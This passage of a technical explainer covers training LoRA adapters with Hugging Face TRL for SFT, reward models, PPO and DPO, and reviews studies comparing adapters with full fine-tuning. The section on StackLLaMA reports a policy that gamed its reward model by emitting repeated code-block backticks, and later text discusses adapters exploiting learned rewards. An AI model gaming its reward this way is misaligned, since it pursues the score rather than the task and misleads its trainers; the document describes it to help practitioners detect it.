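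These judgments are cheap, but they don't quite fit the assumptions of RLHF. Votes on a public site depend not only on an answer's quality but also on when it appeared and how many people saw it. People wrote the answers, not the model being trained, so the reward model had to learn from human posts and then score machine-written ones.

For SFT, Hugging Face trained a rank-16 adapter on an 8-bit base model for a few thousand steps. The guide uses packing, which joins many texts with an end marker between them and cuts the joined text into pieces of equal length, so no computation goes to padding. Hugging Face then merged the adapter into the base model to produce a plain SFT model.

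The reward model came next, using a rank-8 adapter with an alpha of 32. These settings multiply the adapter's correction by 4, twice the multiplier in TRL's command-line defaults. Hugging Face trained the model for one epoch on 100,000 pairs, with a batch size of 4, and held out another 50,000 pairs for evaluation. The usual measure is the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, and guessing would give 50%.

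In the PPO stage, the policy and the reference shared the frozen 8-bit SFT model, and PPO trained only the policy's adapter and value head. The loop is a modified version of the film-review script. The reward model is still named `sentiment_pipe`, and a comment describes the result as a sentiment score. The loop also subtracts a fixed baseline from each score, a simple way to handle the arbitrary offset in a reward model's output.

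The reward model was a separate network in the PPO loop. Hugging Face describes merging the reward model's adapter into the frozen model and saving the result, so PPO had to keep a second 7B model, about 7 GB in 8-bit precision, in memory alongside the policy.

### The policy that wrote code-block marks

Answers with blocks of code tend to get more votes on Stack Exchange, and the reward model learned this. In some runs, the reward suddenly jumped, and the policy's answers were mostly repetitions of the three backticks that open and close a code block. According to *StackLlama*, this happened fairly rarely, and the KL penalty should generally prevent it.

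The usual curves would not reveal this failure. Hugging Face describes `objective/rlhf_reward`, the score minus the KL penalty, as the number that should keep going up if PPO is working. It also goes up during an exploit, as long as the extra score is larger than the extra penalty. A sharp rise in `objective/kl` at the same time is a warning sign, but reading the answers is more reliable. `PPOTrainer` logs samples of them during training for this purpose.

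Hugging Face released StackLLaMA after many experiments, failed runs and hyperparameter sweeps, and described evaluating it against other models as work still to be done. The model is good evidence that the three stages can run with adapters from start to finish, but much weaker evidence that the PPO stage improved the answers.

The demonstration did not use consumer hardware either. A list of scripts in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes the PPO stage as distributed fine-tuning, which means it was spread over several GPUs, and the guide's example launch commands are for a machine with eight. The main reason was probably time rather than memory. Hugging Face warns that training on one GPU might be very slow even when the model fits. By the rule of thumb, the policy needs 8.4 to 9.8 GB and the reward model brings the total to about 17 GB, which could fit on a 24 GB card with short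 texts.

Adapters also let Hugging Face share the results of its training without redistributing LLaMA's weights, which Meta's license did not allow. It released only the trained adapters, including *Llama-se-rm-peft* for the reward model and *Llama-se-rl-peft* for the policy. People who had obtained LLaMA from Meta could combine them with their own copy.

### One base for every role

TRL can also avoid the separate reward model. In multi-adapter PPO, the frozen base carries one adapter for the policy and another for the reward model. The program loads both at once:

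```python
model = AutoModelForCausalLMWithValueHead.from_pretrained(
    "my-sft-model",
    peft_config=policy_lora,             # new, trainable
    reward_adapter="my-reward-adapter",  # trained earlier
)
```

To score an answer, the method `compute_reward_score` switches to the reward adapter, runs the base, and applies the scoring head. For the reference's probabilities, the program turns the adapters off. The extra weights for a 7B LLaMA, with adapters on the query and value matrices, are then very few:

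| Role | What it needs besides the shared base | Extra weights |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A rank-16 adapter | 8.4 million |
| Reference | Nothing | 0 |
| Reward model | A rank-8 adapter and a scoring head | 4.2 million |
| Value prediction | A value head on the policy | About 4,100 |

Together these take about 50 MB at 32-bit precision, whereas four separate 7B models would take 28 GB even at 8-bit precision. The optimizer stores averages only for the policy's adapter and the value head, because the reward adapter stays fixed during PPO.

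Sharing the base model saves memory but not computation, because the base still runs separately for the policy, the reference and the reward model. The value head adds almost no time because it uses the policy's output. But gradients from its errors also flow into the policy's adapter, so predicting rewards and writing better answers compete for the same small set of weights.

Hugging Face specifies that the reward adapter and PPO must use the same base model, with the same weights. If SFT produced an adapter, the user should therefore merge it into the base model first, then train the reward adapter and run PPO on the merged model. A reward adapter trained on the original LLaMA would load onto the merged model without an error because the matrix shapes match, but it would be applied to weights it was not trained with.

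Hugging Face labels multi-adapter PPO experimental and warns that its convergence "has not been extensively tested." There is no obvious reason for it to fail, since each role computes the same thing as it would with separate copies of the base model and adapters. But without published runs for comparison, a user whose run goes wrong can't easily tell whether a bad setting or the method itself caused the problem.

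### PPO in current TRL

When TRL 1.0 came out in March 2026, Hugging Face listed the trainers for SFT, DPO, reward models, RLOO and GRPO as stable. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization) are reinforcement learning methods that generate several answers to each prompt and compare their rewards. They need no value head. For mathematics or code, the reward often comes from a program that checks the answer, in which case there is no reward model to store either.

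`PPOTrainer` is now in `trl.experimental.ppo`. Hugging Face decides which methods become stable by weighing how much people use them against the work needed to maintain them, so this placement is not a judgment of how well PPO works.

The multi-adapter example no longer matches the trainer. In the guide just after release 0.25.1, the example passes the combined model to `PPOTrainer` and tells users to call `compute_reward_score` in their training loop. This worked in 2023, when users wrote the loop themselves and called `step` for each update. According to its Hugging Face page, the current trainer runs the loop itself and takes its scores from a separate `reward_model` argument, so users have nowhere to put the call. The example's import line is up to date, but the method it shows was written for the old trainer. A user who wants multi-adapter PPO today would have to stay on an old release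 or modify the trainer. Merging the reward adapter and passing the result as `reward_model` is simpler, but it again requires a second full model.

The current trainer also uses a separate `value_model` instead of the small value head, and `peft_config` adds an adapter only to the policy. PPO trains all of the value model's weights unless the user freezes most of them or gives the model its own adapter. Training a 7B value model in bf16 takes 84 GB, and the policy and reward model add 14 GB each, for a total of 112 GB before activations. Passing a `peft_config` made PPO fit on a small card in 2023, but it no longer does.

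Hugging Face tested the current PPO trainer by training the 1-billion-parameter model Pythia to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, preferred the PPO model's summaries 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the SFT model. These rates don't add up to 100%, so the judge presumably compared each model's summaries with the same third set. The published command sets no adapter options, so the result supports PPO with full fine-tuning but doesn't show how well PPO works with adapters.

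## Does training an adapter match training the whole model?

After pretraining, a LoRA adapter can usually match or nearly match full fine-tuning if it covers all the large matrices, has enough weights for the dataset, and trains at a suitable learning rate. Published comparisons disagree partly because many fail to meet one of these conditions. In their review, *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026) write that LoRA performs only slightly worse than full fine-tuning and can even do better when full fine-tuning overfits. They focus on how the methods work rather than on scores, because scores are hard to compare fairly across different models, datasets and tests.

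Only a few of the comparisons below used TRL. The others are evidence about LoRA, and only indirectly about TRL's trainers.

### Supervised fine-tuning and adapter size

The most systematic evidence comes from Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). The researchers trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in each condition. On two SFT datasets, one of general instructions and one of reasoning, high-rank LoRA reduced the loss about as fast as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters kept up at first, then learned more slowly, and the lowest ranks fell behind soonest.

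Thinking Machines Lab explains this by capacity. Earlier research suggests that a network can store about 2 bits per weight, and typical training text contains about 1 bit of information per token. A rank-1 adapter on every matrix of Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million weights, enough to store about 6 million bits. Ten thousand answers of 1,000 tokens each contain up to 10 million bits. A model can learn a task without memorizing every answer, so this count overstates the capacity the adapter needs and is only a rough guide to the right rank.

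Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to repeating the experiments in TRL, recommends rank 256 for SFT. At that rank, an adapter on all layers of Llama 3.1 8B has 0.7 billion trainable weights. The saved adapter takes 1.4 GB in 16 bits instead of a few megabytes. Adam's averages take 5.6 GB, compared with 64 GB for full fine-tuning.

A higher rank can't make up for adapting the wrong layers. In the Thinking Machines Lab experiments, rank-256 adapters on the attention matrices did worse than rank-128 adapters on the feed-forward layers, although both sets of adapters had about 0.25 billion weights. PEFT's usual default, which adapts only the query and value matrices, is therefore a poor choice for matching full fine-tuning. Large batches also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and a higher rank did not help. Hugging Face advises keeping the batch size below 32.

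LoRA falls clearly behind full fine-tuning when the dataset is very large. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics, using about 100,000 prompt-response pairs for instruction tuning and 20 billion tokens for continued pretraining. According to *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), ranks 16 and 64 trailed full fine-tuning in both settings, and rank 256 closed the gap only for instruction tuning. By the count above, 20 billion tokens hold up to 20 billion bits, while a rank-256 adapter on an 8B model can store about 1.4 billion.

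Smaller gaps are harder to interpret. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* also describes a 2022 re-examination, which found that earlier studies reporting parity had used the same data to choose and score their checkpoints. With separate data and 10 to 20 random seeds, LoRA scored 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points below full fine-tuning on tasks with more than 1,000 examples. *AdaMame* (2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model was more accurate with LoRA (60.6%) than with full fine-tuning (59.2%).

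### Reward models

*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) compares adapter training with full training for reward models and for the policies trained against them. The Google researchers worked with PaLM 2 and Gemini Pro models and did not use TRL. The table gives their results for PaLM 2 S, the largest of the three PaLM 2 sizes they trained. The LoRA ranges cover ranks 1, 4, 8 and 16.

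| Task | Reward model, full | Reward model, LoRA | Policy, full | Policy, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers | 76.6% | 75.0–79.1% | 96.6% | 96.4–98.2% |
| Helpful answers | 83.2% | 80.9–82.2% | 63.0% | 57.9–61.3% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 78.7% | 77.0–79.7% | 87% | 84.2–86.5% |
| Summaries of chat messages | – | – | 73.2% | 73.1–75.5% |
| Operating a phone's interface | 93.1% | 90.8–92.2% | 81.6% | 77.7–86.4% |

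The reward-model columns show accuracy on held-out data. LoRA was about as accurate as full fine-tuning on harmlessness and Reddit summaries, but one to two points less accurate at every rank on the other two tasks. For questions about images, LoRA reward models based on Gemini Pro were 0.6 to 1.2 points less accurate than the fully tuned one. Sidahmed and colleagues put adapters only on the attention matrices, so adapters on every layer might have closed some of these gaps.

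Rank made no consistent difference to the reward models, which fits the capacity argument. Knowing which of two answers is better provides at most one bit of information, so the 100,000 pairs used for StackLLaMA's reward model provided at most 100,000 bits. A rank-8 adapter on the query and value matrices has about 4.2 million weights.

Training the reward models with LoRA took 43 to 74% of the peak memory of full fine-tuning and ran 1.15 to 1.9 times as fast. LoRA helped less in reinforcement learning, which took 74 to 80% of the memory and ran 1.05 to 1.3 times as fast. Reinforcement learning also involves generating answers, scoring them and computing the reference model's probabilities, and an adapter saves little time or memory on these steps.

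Some researchers now assume that adapters match full fine-tuning. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) used rank-256 adapters for SFT, the reward model and the policy, on the expectation that they would represent full fine-tuning. That expectation is reasonable given the results above, but the paper's use of adapters is not further evidence for it.

### DPO

The evidence on DPO is much more limited. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters, to recognize whether two questions have the same meaning. After SFT alone, full fine-tuning reached 89.87% accuracy and rank-8 LoRA 87.70%. DPO raised these to 90.05% and 88.48%, narrowing the gap from 2.17 to 1.57 points.

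This experiment differed a lot from a normal `DPOTrainer` run. Feng and Yang wrote their own training code and used PEFT for the adapters. Their preferred and rejected answers were the right and wrong labels, their loss left out the reference model, and they ran each setting once. The search they describe for DPO settings used only the fully tuned model. By the one-bit count, DPO on ordinary preference pairs should need little adapter capacity, but this experiment can't confirm that for larger models.

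### Reinforcement learning

Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, ran an early test of PPO with LoRA. They modified AlpacaFarm, a research library for RLHF, instead of TRL because it included a thorough evaluation. Using AlpacaFarm's published SFT and reward models, they ran only the PPO stage on LLaMA 7B, with 20,000 instructions and rank-8 adapters on the attention matrices. Training took about ten hours on two 80 GB A100s, whereas full fine-tuning with AlpacaFarm needed eight A100s.

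A pool of AI judges compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The PPO model trained with LoRA won 47.5% of the time, AlpacaFarm's published, fully tuned PPO model 46.7%, and the SFT model 37.0%. The standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 1.8 points at this sample size, so the two PPO models effectively tied.

The comparison has other limits. Sun and colleagues lacked the hardware to run full fine-tuning themselves, so they used a published model. That model had trained for the equivalent of 40 of their steps, while the LoRA result comes from step 100. They used a single dataset, and text-davinci-003 was both the opponent and one of the judges.

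The models also wrote biographies of 183 people. The SFT model got 39.7% of its facts right, the fully tuned PPO model 34.5%, and the LoRA policy 39.4%. The fully tuned model's answers were longer, at 248 tokens against 171, which might explain some of its errors. But a LoRA policy trained without the KL penalty averaged 218 tokens and still got 38.4% right, so length probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

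Sidahmed and colleagues trained the policies in the last two columns of the table with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO, and used an AI judge to score them. LoRA was slightly worse than full fine-tuning at every rank for helpfulness and Reddit summaries, but at rank 16 it was ahead on chat summaries and the phone tasks. With the smallest PaLM 2 model, LoRA's win rate on Reddit summaries was 31.7%, against 48.4% for full fine-tuning. With the middle size, LoRA led by 17 points on the phone tasks. Such large gaps in both directions suggest that individual runs varied a lot.

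Thinking Machines Lab found that even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on math problems. This fits the capacity argument, because the policy learns from one reward at the end of each answer instead of from every token. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 answers each provides at most 320,000 bits if the reward is simply right or wrong. A reward model's score can carry more information, but even 256 distinguishable levels would give only 8 bits per answer, or about 2.6 million in total, which a rank-1 adapter could still hold. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train even fewer weights, under 10,000.

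Hugging Face reproduced the rank-1 result in TRL by training the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 with GRPO for 500 steps. The average training reward rose along the same curve as with full fine-tuning, but this comparison does not include scores on new problems.

Another comparison in TRL favored full fine-tuning over standard LoRA. In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on math problems. Its average score rose from 40.5 to 42.5 with rank-32 LoRA and to 44.9 with full fine-tuning. DoRA, a variant of LoRA that learns the size and direction of the weights separately, scored highest, at 46.6. Contrary to Thinking Machines Lab, the researchers found rank 1 too small. However, they describe using the same settings for all methods, including a learning rate of 1e-5. Hugging Face suggests that rate for LoRA but one-tenth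 of it for full fine-tuning. Tuning the rate for each method might change the ranking.

A high rank can also reduce accuracy. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on difficult math problems and reached 79.3% accuracy at ranks 1 and 4, 73.1% at rank 64 and only 4.7% at rank 128. Thinking Machines Lab saw no such collapse with the same base model. Kazakov and Javat attribute the difference to a combination of batch size, training length, learning-rate schedule and other method details. Hugging Face recommends ranks 1 to 32 for reinforcement learning, which avoids the problem.

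It is also easy to blame too many of LoRA's weak results on limited capacity. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared three reward signals based on written grading criteria. Full fine-tuning scored between 0.296 and 0.330 depending on the signal, while rank-32 LoRA scored 0.295 with all three. The paper suggests that the adapter was too small. But by the bit count, rank 32 should be plenty, and a learning rate too low for LoRA could produce the same pattern.

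### Why LoRA needs a higher learning rate

TRL's adapter guide recommends about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, such as 2e-4 instead of 2e-5 for SFT and 1e-5 instead of 1e-6 for GRPO. Hugging Face explains that an adapter has fewer trainable weights, so each needs a larger update.

Tests by Thinking Machines Lab support using a learning rate about ten times higher for an adapter than for the whole model. The lab estimated the best multiplier at 9.8 for SFT, based on 14 Llama and Qwen models, and also found a ratio of about ten in reinforcement learning. The results fit less well with the explanation that adapters need a higher rate because they train fewer weights. If that were the reason, rank 512 should need a much lower rate than rank 4, because it has 128 times as many weights, but the best rate changed by less than a factor of two over that range. Rank 1 has the fewest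 weights and should have needed the highest rate, but its best rate was lower.

The best learning rate barely depends on rank because LoRA divides its correction by r. The product BA is a sum of r simple matrices, so (α/r)BA is α times their average. At the first step, the expected change is the same for each of these matrices, so averaging more of them doesn't change the expected result. This explains why one rate suits many ranks, but not why that rate is ten times higher than the rate for full training. Thinking Machines Lab says it has no adequate theory for the factor of ten. It tried to derive the factor and got the model's width divided by 2α, which is 64 for a width of 4,096 and an α of 32.

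The size of the first updates depends on alpha times the learning rate, so alpha needs to be tuned as carefully as the learning rate. Sun and colleagues used an alpha of 64 and found that an alpha of 1, the default in the original LoRA code, lowered the win rate by about 6 points. If they left the learning rate unchanged, the first updates were 64 times smaller, and the policy may have learned too slowly.

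Hugging Face suggests two learning rates for DPO with LoRA, both about ten times a starting rate. In the adapter guide, it goes from 5e-7 to 5e-6, and on the `DPOTrainer` page, from 1e-6 to about 1e-5. The reason given on the trainer page, that "only new parameters are being learned", doesn't explain the size of the increase. The Thinking Machines Lab experiments did not include DPO, so it makes sense to try both rates on a small part of the data.

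### Does an adapter make the KL penalty unnecessary?

When Sun and colleagues removed the KL penalty, the win rate rose from 47.5% to 48.2%. They proposed that LoRA itself limits how much the policy can change, because most of the model's weights stay frozen, and that PPO might therefore not need a reference policy.

Some SFT results support the first part of this idea. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites a finding that instruction tuning with LoRA shifts the model's token probabilities less than full fine-tuning does. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that safety training with LoRA made reasoning models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, while preserving more of their reasoning ability. These results may not carry over to PPO, because SFT trains the model to imitate fixed answers, while PPO trains it to produce whatever the reward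 model scores highly, including outputs that get high scores by mistake.

A low rank doesn't limit how far the policy can move, because multiplying B by ten makes the correction ten times larger without changing its rank. When Sun and colleagues removed the KL penalty, the KL divergence was about six times as large by step 180 as with the standard penalty. The win rate was still between 47 and 49%, but they didn't run full fine-tuning without the penalty, which they acknowledge is necessary to show that LoRA was responsible. Across their runs, win rates dropped once the divergence grew beyond a moderate level.

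Training an adapter instead of the whole model isn't enough to prevent it from exploiting the reward model. Some StackLLaMA runs did so despite using both an adapter and a KL penalty. Adapters can also learn superficial features quickly. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (Mishra, Awasthi and colleagues, 2026) used PPO in TRL to train a rank-16 adapter on Mistral 7B, with a reward that measured length, varied vocabulary and punctuation, but not medical accuracy. Within about 170 updates, the model was writing longer answers despite a KL penalty. The longer answers were intended, but an adapter could learn an unintended feature of a reward model in the same way.

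Many recent runs on math problems, including those of Yin and colleagues, leave out the penalty. This doesn't show that adapters make the penalty unnecessary, because Yin and colleagues left it out for full fine-tuning too, and the model still improved. A program that checks the final answer is also harder to fool than a reward model.

When the policy and reference share a base model, dropping the penalty saves only one forward pass per batch. It would have saved more for Sun and colleagues, who kept the reference as a separate model on their second GPU. Keeping the penalty is the safer choice for PPO against a learned reward model.
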